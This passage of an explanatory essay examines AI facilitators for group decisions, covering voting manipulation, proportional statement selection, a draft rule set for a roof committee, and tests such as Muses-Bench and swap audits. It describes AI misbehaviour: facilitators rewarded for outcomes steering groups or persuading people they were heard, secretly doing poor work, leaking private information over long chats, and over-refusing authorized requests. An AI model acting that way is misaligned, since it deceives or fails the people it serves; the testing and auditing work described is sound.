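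A rule that uses only rankings ignores how strongly people claim to feel. Member 3 already ranks R first, so raising its score to 10 changes nothing. (The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, would leave all four options tied in this example, because the two-to-one majorities run in circles.)

But people can manipulate rankings in other ways. The Borda count gives three points for a first choice, two for a second, one for a third and none for a fourth. With honest rankings, Q and S tie at five points each. If member 3, who prefers S to Q, falsely ranks S above R, S wins with six points. Member 1 can respond by falsely ranking Q above P, which produces another tie. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, proves that with at least three possible winners, any rule that picks one winner from rankings without using chance either lets one person dictate the result or sometimes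 rewards a false ranking.

An AI mediator may also misjudge honest people. It often has to infer preferences from what members write, so it might give too much weight to someone who calls every inconvenience a disaster. Tessler and colleagues note that language models may be less accurate at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or another language. They suggest letting members see and correct the AI's predictions, and having the AI ask questions when it is unsure. Corrections would help Helen if the AI had misunderstood her, but they would also give Ruth another chance to exaggerate.

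### Representing many people with a few statements

A large group sometimes needs a short list of statements that shows what its members think, rather than a single decision. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, have defined what it means for such a list to be representative.

Suppose 100 residents of a housing estate are discussing a ban on dogs, and the organizers want a list of five statements. Justified representation protects any group of at least 100 / 5 = 20 people who all approve of the same statement. The list must include a statement that at least one of them approves of. In general, with n people and k statements on the list, it protects any such group of at least n/k people.

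This guarantee is weak because a single statement that everyone approves of, such as "Owners should clean up after their dogs," is enough to satisfy it. The other four statements could all come from one dog owner, and forty residents who want to keep the ban might find nothing about the ban on the list.

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposed a stronger version called balanced justified representation. It requires a way to match every resident to one statement on the list, with about n/k residents per statement. Residents rate how well each statement captures their whole view, so a bland statement that everyone can accept won't score highly. A matching fails if at least n/k residents would all give some other statement a certain rating or higher, but all rate their own matches lower than that.

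Suppose the 40 residents rate "Keep the ban" at 9 and everything else much lower. If the list leaves it out, they are numerous enough to object. If only one statement calls for keeping the ban, it can match only 20 of them, and the other 20 can still object. They therefore need two of the five statements, in proportion to their numbers, though the two could give different reasons for the ban. With 39 supporters, one statement would be enough, because the remaining 19 would be one short of the 20 needed to object.

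*Generative Social Choice* (2025), a follow-up with the same main title, explains that without balance, a list could give equal space to a statement and its opposite even if far more people agreed with one of them.

Fish and colleagues also designed a process that produces a balanced list. It relies on a language model for two tasks, predicting how a given person would rate any statement and writing new statements for a given set of people. In the example, it would work like this:

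1. The model writes the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the 100 residents is as high as possible.
2. The process matches that statement to the 20 residents who rate it highest, and sets them aside.
3. It repeats both steps with the remaining 80 residents, then 60, 40 and 20.

Maximizing the 20th-highest of the 100 ratings is a compromise between maximizing the lowest, which might lead the model to write something bland, and maximizing only the highest, which might please just one person.

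A short proof shows why no group of 20 residents can object to the result. Suppose 20 residents would all rate some missing statement at 9 or more, but were all matched to statements they rate below 9. When the process first matched one of them, all 20 were still available, so the model could have written the missing statement, whose 20th-highest rating is at least 9. The statement it wrote must have a 20th-highest rating at least that high, so everyone matched in that round rated it 9 or more. That includes one of the 20, which contradicts the assumption that they all rated their matches below 9.

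The proof assumes that the model predicts ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. Fish and colleagues accept that real models don't, and test those abilities separately. In a trial, they used 100 people's opinions on abortion policy to produce five statements, then asked another 100 people in the United States how well their matched statement captured their view. Eighty-four answered "excellently" or "exceptionally," and only one chose a rating below "well." This is a good result on a divisive subject, and newer models should predict better. But the proof doesn't protect a minority whose ratings the model systematically mispredicts.

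A balanced list can also contain several similar statements. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* compared selection methods on real discussions and found that none was best on every measure. For lists of up to about five opinions, a new method that combined balance with a preference for varied opinions gave the best compromise between proportionality and diversity.

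These guarantees do little for a lone dissenter. If the roof committee issues one statement, n/k is 3, so the rule protects only a view that all three members share. If it issues three statements, Helen gets her own, but the committee still has to choose a contractor. On the housing estate, the rule would protect her view only if 19 other people shared it.

Organizers could try to protect smaller groups. *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (2026) describes a variant that multiplies the protected group size by a number α. With α at 0.5, a group of ten residents would qualify for protection. But if the estate had ten groups of ten, each wanting a different statement, five statements couldn't satisfy them all. Proportional rules can also reward dishonesty. A resident who expects a popular statement to make the list anyway can pretend to dislike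 it, so that the rule is more likely to add another statement they like.

### Targets for the result and targets for the process

The rules above are outcome targets, because they judge an AI by what the group ends up with. An alternative is to give the AI process targets, which tell it how to behave whatever the group decides. Four are especially relevant to a facilitator:

- Every member has an equal opportunity to speak.
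- When the facilitator repeats or summarizes a point, it keeps the speaker's meaning, including any conditions.
- It gives no member private help that the others don't know about.
- It has no preference about the result, so it would behave the same way if the options swapped places.

An outcome target can encourage a facilitator to steer the group. If developers reward it for the sum of members' scores, and it predicts that Q has the highest sum, it gets more reward by moving the group toward Q, perhaps by persuading member 3 to give up R. Rewarding it for members' satisfaction after the meeting has a similar problem, since convincing people that they were heard may be easier than making sure they influence the decision. A facilitator with process targets doesn't need to estimate anyone's utility, and members can notice some violations of those targets themselves.

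But a fair process can still produce a bad decision, and process targets such as equal speaking time can make one more likely. Suppose the roof committee has nine minutes and each fact takes one minute to explain. Helen knows five facts that nobody else knows, while Ruth and Omar each know one. If everyone gets exactly three minutes, the committee hears at most five of the seven facts. If Helen can speak for longer, it can hear all seven with two minutes to spare, so equal opportunity to speak should not require equal speaking time.

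Equal influence can also reduce accuracy. Suppose Helen judges contractors' guarantees correctly 90% of the time, and Ruth and Omar do so 60% of the time. If they judge independently and the majority decides, the committee will be right about 79% of the time. It would do better to follow Helen, if it knew she was the expert.

Confidentiality can keep a group from pooling what it knows. Coordination is harder when some information is missing at the start, even if people will provide it when asked. In tests by Yang and colleagues, GLM-5.3, a 2026 model, successfully scheduled 85% of meetings when everyone gave their availability at the start and 75% when it had to ask for some of it. If Helen privately tells the facilitator about B's lawsuit and asks it not to tell anyone, the problem is harder still, because the committee may need that information. The facilitator could ask, "Has anyone checked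 whether either firm is facing legal action?", but that hints at the secret, and the others wouldn't know why it had asked.

Neutrality can conflict with correcting mistakes. If all three members believe that B is insured, but B's certificate in their shared folder expired last year, pointing this out will help A. A facilitator that stayed silent to avoid favoring A would fail to help the committee when it needed help. A better standard is to correct clear factual errors regardless of which option benefits.

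Designers can use both kinds of target, one for testing and the other for real meetings. In tests, they can compare versions of a facilitator by how often groups find the best option in hidden profile tasks, where the researchers know the answer. In a real meeting, where nobody knows the answer, the facilitator can follow the process rules that did well in those tests. Developers can then aim for good decisions without giving the facilitator a target that encourages it to push for a particular option.

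### A draft specification for the roof committee

The following rules are short enough for Ruth, Omar and Helen to read and agree on before they start:

1. The facilitator serves all three members equally. The cooperative's board may add rules if all three can read them. Contractors and other outsiders can supply information but can't give instructions.
2. If members give conflicting instructions, the facilitator tells the group and waits. Two members can settle a question of procedure, such as when to vote, but can't suspend these rules. A later message doesn't cancel another member's earlier one. The facilitator never recommends a contractor.
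3. Before anyone states a preference, the facilitator asks each member for facts about both contractors. Anyone may decline, and anyone with more to tell may take longer.
4. The facilitator doesn't repeat private messages, hint at them or use them to choose its questions unless the sender agrees. It helps a member prepare an argument only if everyone knows and can get the same help.
5. The minutes include every distinct objection and the reason for it, in words that the objector has approved, even if only one person holds it. They give the number of members who hold each view. The facilitator calls a decision unanimous only after each member has confirmed it.
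6. Before the vote, the facilitator asks once whom else the decision affects and whether anyone has consulted them.
7. The facilitator won't help the group seriously harm anyone, including one of its members. If it refuses a request for this reason, it tells all three.
8. Otherwise, it stays silent unless a member asks it something, someone has had no chance to speak, the group is about to vote without answering an objection, or a claim contradicts a document that all three can open. It writes no more than 60 words at a time.

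If Ruth privately asks the facilitator to shorten Helen's objection in the minutes, rule 5 bars it from doing so without Helen's approval. If Helen tells it about the lawsuit, rule 4 allows it to ask her whether she would share the information or let it do so. If she refuses, the committee may hire B without knowing about the lawsuit. The reason to accept this risk is that people who don't trust the facilitator to keep a secret may tell it nothing. A committee that cares more about pooling information could ban private messages instead, and Helen would then know not to tell the facilitator anything in confidence.

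Some of the rules require judgment. If Helen says that the guarantee excludes the chimney and Ruth replies, "I'm sure it'll be fine," the facilitator has to decide whether Ruth has answered the objection. It could avoid judging the argument by asking Helen whether she is satisfied. But if Helen is afraid of offending Ruth, she may say yes even when she isn't satisfied.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, generally favors good judgment over strict rules because rules can't anticipate every situation. It also acknowledges that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and are harder to manipulate. Those advantages matter more in a group. A single user who dislikes an assistant's judgment can tell it to do something else. In a group, other members may like that judgment, so a member who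 thinks it is unfair needs a rule to point to.

The committee also needs to prevent one member from quietly changing the specification. Whoever sets up the facilitator can put the rules in its developer instructions, which outrank what any member writes in the chat. But OpenAI and Anthropic both note that users may not see such instructions, so all three members should have a copy.

Written instructions alone don't guarantee confidentiality. Yang and colleagues recommend using checks outside the model to control access to information. For example, the software could use one copy of the model for Helen's private chat and another for messages to the group, and pass information between them only with her permission, so that the second copy couldn't leak a secret it had never received.

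### People who are not in the room

The committee's choice also affects people outside it, such as top-floor residents who would live behind scaffolding all summer. Askell and colleagues distinguish between Claude's principals and other people whose interests it should still consider. An interpreter, for example, works for one side of a conversation but should be honest and considerate toward the other. The top-floor residents can't give the committee's facilitator instructions, but it shouldn't help the committee overlook their interests.

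An AI could also speak for absent people. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) tested this in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability, using a tool that transcribed the discussion live and simulated comments from relevant people who weren't there. Participants and facilitators said the tool started new discussions and raised perspectives they hadn't considered. They also found some comments too general, and worried that people might come to rely on AI instead of trying to understand others themselves.

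*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) casts more doubt on using language models as representatives. Its experiments used the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures whether people who agree about the relevant considerations also agree about what to do. When groups of models had to engage with very different perspectives, they converged on the considerations but not on their preferences, and their scores on the index did not change. The paper concludes that simulated deliberation differs from human deliberation in kind, not just in accuracy.

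This is a strong reason not to give a simulated resident a vote, but a weaker reason not to use one to suggest questions, since the committee can check whether a concern is real. "Would scaffolding block anyone's only exit?" is a useful question even if no resident has asked it. But when the affected people live upstairs, asking them is easy and much more reliable, so rule 6 has the facilitator ask whether anyone has consulted them instead of inventing their answer.

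### Groups with harmful aims

A facilitator can serve all its principals fairly and still help them harm someone else. Suppose the committee agrees to hide the leak from a family that is buying the top-floor apartment. If each member gains 3 points and the family loses 50, the members' utilities add up to 9, a total that leaves out the family's loss. Any rule for combining the three members' scores could favor the plan. A group statement that represented the members perfectly would still express their shared wish to deceive the buyers.

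Limits on harm therefore have to come from outside the group's preferences. In Yang and colleagues' formula, these limits would restrict F, the set of allowed actions. OpenAI's specification rules out helping with severe harms, such as terrorism and mass surveillance, and with efforts to manipulate people or erode participation in civic processes. Askell and colleagues want Claude not to help people who have clearly shown that they intend to harm others. When Claude declines, it needn't always explain why, but it should say openly that it isn't helping. A facilitator that secretly did a poor job would be deceiving its principals, and they couldn't correct it if it had misunderstood them.

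The same limit should protect members from one another. Askell and colleagues let businesses that use Claude restrict how it helps their customers, but not turn it against those customers' basic interests. A group needs a similar rule for its majority. Ruth and Omar may outvote Helen and end the discussion, but they shouldn't be able to make the facilitator mislead her about what B's guarantee covers.

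Most selfish decisions are much less serious than fraud. The committee might schedule the noisiest work for hours when its members are out and their neighbors are home. If the facilitator refused to help, it would replace the committee's judgment with its own. Asking once whether anyone has talked to the neighbors leaves the decision with the committee, though its members may answer no and carry on.

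## How to check whether an AI serves the group

A language model can break even clear rules, so the roof committee should test its facilitator before relying on it. For each rule in the facilitator's specification, a tester can decide in advance what to vary, what to measure and what counts as a failure.

| Rule | What the tester varies | What the tester measures | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve all members equally | Speakers' names, ranks and order | How often the minutes keep each person's objection | The rates differ by more than 3 percentage points |
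| Report conflicting instructions and wait | Who gives each instruction and who writes last | What the facilitator does next | It obeys one member without telling the group |
| Keep private messages private | The secret, and how hard others press for it | Messages and questions to everyone else | The secret or a hint appears |
| Record every distinct objection | When the objection comes up and how many people share it | What the minutes say about it | It is missing, vague or credited to the wrong person |
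| Never recommend a contractor | Which contractor has which strengths and weaknesses | Questions about each contractor | It questions one firm more, whichever facts describe that firm |
| Stay silent without a reason to speak | Whether the discussion contains a reason | The facilitator's messages | It speaks without a reason or misses one |

The 3-point limit is the committee's choice. A stricter limit would catch smaller biases but require more test discussions. Most of these tests can use invented discussions, so a developer can easily repeat them whenever the model or its instructions change.

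### Swapping names, ranks and order

A swap test changes one feature that shouldn't matter and leaves everything else alone. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), which audits language models that judge how urgently emergency patients need care, shows how to separate features that usually go together. Its main test changes both a patient's gender and first name, while other versions change only the gender or replace the name with another from the same gender and racial group. Someone testing an AI facilitator could change "Helen" to "Henry," exchange Helen's and Ruth's job titles, or move Helen's objection from the middle of the meeting to the start.

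Models can give more weight to what higher-status people say. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) describes a model that recommended buying a company's shares when the analysis came from a top bank analyst, but only holding them when the same figures came from an amateur investor's blog. In simulated conversations in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), higher-status speakers persuaded the small model Qwen 2.5 7B 30.9% of the time, compared with 25.0% for lower-status speakers. The gap was smaller for larger models such as GPT-5.

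The numbers in this example are invented. A tester writes 200 committee discussions, each containing one objection, and prepares two versions of each discussion. The chair makes the objection in one version, and a new member makes it in the same words in the other. The facilitator writes minutes for both versions.

| | Keeps the new member's objection | Omits the new member's objection |
|---|---|---|
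| Keeps the chair's objection | 140 | 32 |
| Omits the chair's objection | 10 | 18 |

The minutes include the chair's objection in 172 discussions (86%) and the new member's in 150 (75%). The 95% confidence interval for this 11-point gap is about 5 to 17 points, so the facilitator fails the check.

A model can also give different answers to the same input, even at the setting meant to prevent this, so the tester should run one version twice. Suppose repeating the chair's version changes the result in 20 of the 200 discussions, while changing the speaker changed it in 42. Comparing these counts can reveal a bias that doesn't show up in the average success rates. If 21 of the 42 changes had favored the chair and 21 the new member, both would have had the same success rate, but rank would still have affected what went into the minutes.

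The tester should report the gap in units that matter to the group, such as the number of objections lost. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models that imitate survey respondents, points out that one common measure of effect size divides the average change by how much the changes vary. A tiny change can then look large if it is nearly the same every time.

An AI facilitator should face a stricter test than finding no significant gap, because a test with only 20 discussions would miss most biases. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) uses an equivalence test, which requires the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap to lie within a chosen limit. With a 3-point limit and results that change in 10% of repeated runs, a facilitator would need about 300 discussions to pass, even if the measured gap were zero.

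### Removing a contribution or planting an objection

A tester can check whether Helen influenced the minutes by having the facilitator rewrite them without what she said, which is the removal test Zaghouani proposes for group statements. Comparing the two versions gives better evidence of influence than looking for similar wording, because "a suitable guarantee" may resemble Helen's message but come from Omar's. The tester should produce several versions with and without her contribution, since the wording will vary even when the input stays the same.

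The test can miss shared influence. If Omar and Helen both mention the chimney, deleting only one of their messages may not change the minutes, so the tester should also delete both together. A change in the minutes also doesn't show that they are accurate. Helen's objection might have influenced them only by adding the sentence "Helen dislikes contractors." Time can also be a problem in a large consultation, since Zaghouani estimates that removal tests would take 15 minutes with 500 participants and 18 hours with 50,000.

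Planting an objection makes it easier to check whether the minutes are accurate, because the tester knows exactly what they should contain. The tester could add "I won't agree to B until its guarantee covers the chimney" at different points in a discussion, with one supporter or several, and check whether the minutes record the speaker, the condition and the reason.

When there are hundreds of test discussions, software can do some of the checking. For example, Cunningham and colleagues used a method that reconstructs each speaker's view from a summary. In their invented debate about doughnuts, this method scored an accurate paraphrase (0.56) above a summary that reversed two speakers' positions (0.50), but ordinary scoring did not. The gap is narrow, so people should still read a sample.

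The same method can separate omission from distortion. Recall measures how much of a speaker's contribution survives in the summary, so it is low when the minutes leave Helen out. Precision measures how much of what the summary attributes to the speaker is supported by the original, and inventing a reason for Helen's objection would lower it.

### Muses-Bench: conflicts, secrets and schedules

Yang and colleagues built Muses-Bench, a set of tests for AIs that serve several people, and ran it on 26 models. It has three parts:

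- **Conflicting instructions.** Between two and ten users make requests, and some requests conflict. The model must choose which to follow, giving priority to the group's overall goal and to users with more authority. A separate test measures whether it carries out the right requests correctly.
- **Access control.** The model guards restricted information, such as salaries. It must answer authorized users and refuse everyone else, including people who pretend to have permission.
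- **Meeting coordination.** The model must find a time that suits all required participants. In half of the 216 cases, it has to ask for some of their availability.

The score for choosing requests, called F1, penalizes both wrong acceptances and wrong refusals. If a model should accept three requests but accepts only two of them, plus one it should refuse, it scores 2 × 2 / (3 + 3), or about 67%. The table shows five models, including those with the highest overall average (GLM-5.3) and the lowest (Llama 3 8B).

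| Model | Chooses the right requests | Carries them out | Refuses unauthorized users | Answers authorized users | Schedules the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

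Conflicting requests from users made most models less accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, carried out 94.2% of what it should have when requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. More explicit rules did not reliably help. When Yang and colleagues gave four older models a register of everyone's role and authority and a procedure for resolving conflicts, Qwen3-30B improved by about 7 points, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about 6 points worse. So the committee can't assume that a longer specification will make its facilitator follow instructions better.

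Claude Sonnet 4.5 also seemed to rely partly on job titles. When titles conflicted with the stated authority, such as when an intern had the final say, its accuracy fell by 6.7 points. Three other models showed no detectable change.

A privacy test needs to measure both how much an AI reveals to unauthorized users and how often it answers authorized requests, because a facilitator that never answered anyone would score perfectly on the first measure. In the access scores, GPT-5.6 Sol revealed almost nothing to unauthorized users, but it also failed to answer about 40% of authorized requests.

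Privacy also tended to get worse as conversations continued. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 98.6 to 77.8, and by the end the model had leaked something in 36% of conversations. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing. Asking for Helen's secret only once would therefore be a weak test, because Ruth could ask again in different ways throughout a meeting.

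How well an AI protects private information can also depend on who else is present. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell by 20 points when several people were talking to it, but by only 7 when the unauthorized user was alone with it. Three other models did worse in private. GPT-5.2 leaked information in 32% of private conversations with an unauthorized user. A facilitator that offers both group and private chats therefore needs separate tests for each.

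Scheduling was the hardest part for most models. In one case, Llama 3 70B announced a consensus on Wednesday at 10:30 after a required participant had said that time was impossible. Four models' success rates were 15 to 32 points higher on the same scheduling problems when a single organizer passed on everyone's availability. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from keeping track of what different people have said.

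Muses-Bench has two main limits as a test of group service. First, another model, DeepSeek-V3, played the users in the access and scheduling tests. Replacing it with GPT-4o-mini lowered scheduling success by 3 to 28 points, so the scores depend partly on how the simulated users behave. Second, people gave 60 sampled cases an average plausibility rating of 4.18 out of 5, but this doesn't show how often the same failures would happen in a real office.

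Because Muses-Bench fixes its rules in advance, it also can't show whether a rule is fair. The roof committee has no boss, so anyone testing its AI would have to write new cases in which the correct response to a conflict is to tell the group about it and wait. The benchmark doesn't test whether a facilitator prompts quiet people, writes fair recaps or steers a decision.

### Trials with human groups

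Tests on written discussions can't show how people will react to a facilitator. To find that out, researchers need to randomly assign groups to meet with or without one. A third condition could use a simpler alternative, such as the opening reminder that Alsobay and colleagues tested, to show whether groups need the AI or would do equally well with the reminder alone.

Researchers should measure speech, choices, accuracy and how included members feel separately, because a combined score can hide harm. If a facilitator made speaking turns more equal and members happier but shifted every group toward the same contractor, its combined score might still be high.

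The analysis should treat each group as one observation, because people in the same group influence one another. If each group has m members, N people provide about as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent people, where ρ is the share of the variation that lies between groups. For example, if 300 people meet in groups of three and members usually end up agreeing, so that ρ is 0.8, they provide about as much information as 115 independent people.

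Alsobay and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging members' ratings within each group. Córdova and colleagues counted each of their 92 groups once when they compared discussions, but counted each of the 276 people once when they compared usability ratings. Unless they corrected for the grouping, they may have overstated how certain the differences in ratings were. For a trial he designed, Zaghouani recommends 150 people per condition, which would make only 30 groups of five.

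### How many groups a trial needs

Parisi and colleagues had each group meet under every condition, so they could compare a group with itself. For such a paired comparison, the number of groups needed is

G = (z₁ + z₂)² / d², rounded up.

Here z₁ depends on the significance level and is 1.960 for the usual 5%. The value of z₂ depends on power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists, and is 0.842 for 80% power. The effect size, d, is the average difference between a group's facilitated and unfacilitated meetings, divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

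For d = 0.2, the formula gives 2.802² / 0.2², or about 196.3, so the trial needs 197 groups, or 591 people with three in each group. If the difference in the Gini coefficient had a standard deviation of 0.10, this trial could detect an average improvement of 0.02. Detecting an effect half as large, d = 0.1, would require 785 groups.

Researchers also need spare groups, because one person leaving can ruin a group's data. In their second experiment, Parisi and colleagues planned to detect an effect of 0.19. They used a stricter significance level for each of two comparisons, so the formula requires 264 groups. They recruited 796 people, enough for 265 groups, but only 225 groups finished.

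Paired comparisons can make a facilitator look less useful than it is when people learn from it. A group that starts asking for reasons in a facilitated meeting may keep doing so in the next meeting without the facilitator. Randomizing the order helps but doesn't remove this effect. Having each group meet under only one condition would avoid it, but detecting an effect of d = 0.2 would then take about 393 groups per condition, with d now measured against the variation between groups.

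### Satisfaction ratings, AI judges and simulated people

Each of these is cheaper to run than a large trial that measures speech and decisions, but each can give misleading results. Satisfaction ratings show whether people liked a meeting, but how included people feel can differ from their measured participation. Parisi and colleagues also warn that people may like a facilitator partly because it is new. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* recommends evaluating the quality of deliberation instead of satisfaction.

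Someone still has to judge that quality, and AI judges can be inconsistent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that reversing the order of two answers changed 32% of verdicts by the small model Qwen3-1.7B and 14.7% of verdicts by the stronger MiniMax-M2.7. A panel of AI judges may not help much, because they often make the same mistakes. Three judges who are each right 80% of the time would reach the right majority verdict about 90% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 80% of the time if they always erred together.

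Some biases are especially dangerous when an AI judges whether a group treated a dissenter fairly. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 biases, including deference to authority and to popular opinion, and found that even strong judges remained highly susceptible to several of them. A judge that defers to the majority might approve minutes that leave out Helen's objection.

AI judges can do well on narrower questions. *Beyond Polarization* tested a model that labeled the positions people took in their statements. Each comparison checked whether the model's label or an individual human rater's was closer to the average of three other raters. The model's label was closer in 36 of 160 comparisons, the human's was closer in 10, and the two were equally close in the rest. A tester could therefore use AI to find every mention of the chimney, but ask people whether the minutes represent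 Helen fairly. Zaghouani also recommends human raters for questions of fair representation.

Simulated participants can make a facilitator look better or worse than it is. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that groups of language models behave differently from human groups and that simulated people often fail to reproduce how conflict unfolds. For example, a simulated Ruth may politely thank Helen for criticizing her brother's firm, when a real person might take offense.

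A match between a simulation and a human result may be weak evidence that the simulation is accurate. Shao and colleagues examined GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from survey experiments. By their equivalence test, 58 predictions matched the human effect to within 0.2 standard deviations. But in 42 of those 58 cases, the human effect was so small that a prediction of no change would also have passed.

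In simulated groups doing a hidden profile task, an AI facilitator drew out about one extra fact, compared with 2.9 in human groups. The simulated groups already mentioned about 27 of the 30 facts without help, which left little room for improvement. Someone who relied on this simulation would underestimate the facilitator because the simulated people were unrealistically willing to share.

Simulations are still useful for finding faults. If a facilitator reveals a secret to a simulated Ruth, the developer has found a real fault and can fix it before anyone is harmed. Success with simulated people is much weaker evidence that the facilitator will succeed with real ones.

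### Verifying a group statement

Testing before use can't cover every discussion. In January 2026, Tessler and colleagues argued that even a mediator designed to be fair needs continued monitoring, with people able to intervene when it goes wrong. They also described what fairness requires of each part of the Habermas Machine.

The candidate statements that the model writes should cover the range of views in the group, because even a perfect election can't select one that it never wrote. Tessler and colleagues suggest checking the full set of statements with the numerical measure of meaning that the 2024 study used to estimate how much weight minorities received. They acknowledge that this check is imperfect, because good common ground may include a new idea rather than just a mixture of the original opinions.

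The model that predicts members' rankings should be equally accurate for everyone. Members rank some of the statements themselves, so an auditor could compare those rankings with the predicted ones. Larger errors for people with minority views, or for those who write in a second language, would be a problem that can't be seen in the average accuracy. Tessler and colleagues also suggest accounting for the model's uncertainty, so that one bad guess about someone's preferences does less damage.

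The election is the easiest part to verify, because anyone with the rankings and the voting rule can repeat the count. A matching result confirms that the software counted correctly, but not that it predicted the rankings correctly.

For large groups, the paper suggests having another AI point out possible flaws to human reviewers, since earlier research found that this kind of help let people find more flaws in summaries. It also calls for red teaming, in which people deliberately try to break a system. Testers could submit exaggerated opinions or insincere critiques and see how much the statement changes. The paper reports no trial of these proposals.

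### Logs, corrections and outside audits

A log that all members can open lets them check what the facilitator did. It should include the facilitator's instructions, the model version, every message to the group and each draft of the minutes. Zaghouani proposes that software check some requirements against the log, such as whether every clause has an identifiable source and whether every complaint received a reply in time. People must still judge whether the reply answered the complaint.

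Open logs conflict with private messages. If every member can read everything sent to an AI facilitator, no one can tell it anything in confidence, and even a record of when a member wrote to it might give that person away. A group could open the log of its group chat to all members and let only an outside auditor, bound to secrecy, inspect the private chats.

Members also need a right to correct the record. Zaghouani imagines 200 people discussing transport, 12 of whom want better access for disabled people. The draft mentions only "inclusive design," so one of the 12 complains that it leaves out wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The system offers three new wordings, and that person chooses one. Each member should be able to correct the account of their own view but nobody else's, since otherwise Ruth could remove Helen's objection from the minutes by claiming to correct it.

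A correction may come too late if a misleading recap has already influenced the vote. Gelauff and colleagues require human involvement in most AI interventions in live discussions on their platform, because some effects on a conversation can't be reversed. This protects participants but reduces the savings from automation. A small committee could instead pause before voting and ask each member whether the latest recap is accurate.

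A dissent note gives further protection. Helen could write two sentences that go to the board with the minutes and that neither the facilitator nor the other members could edit. The board would then see her objection even if the facilitator had left it out. But she would have to sign the note or risk the others guessing who wrote it, so it wouldn't help if she were afraid to disagree openly.

If an AI facilitator slightly favored cheaper contractors in thousands of committees, no single committee would notice, but an outside auditor could look for the pattern across groups. The auditor would need transcripts as well as minutes, because the minutes alone wouldn't show that an objection had been left out. A small sample can rule out only common failures. If an auditor checked 60 randomly chosen meetings and found no missing objections, the facilitator could still be omitting objections in about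 5% of meetings.

Zaghouani recommends giving independent auditors access to the logs, publishing whether the system met its requirements, and asking participants afterward whether anyone dealt with their complaints. He warns that organizers could show only selected sources to make a process look inclusive. He also considers such systems inappropriate where participants have no real influence over the outcome. In a workplace, the team should receive the audit's findings too, because an auditor who reported only to the employer might never share them with employees.
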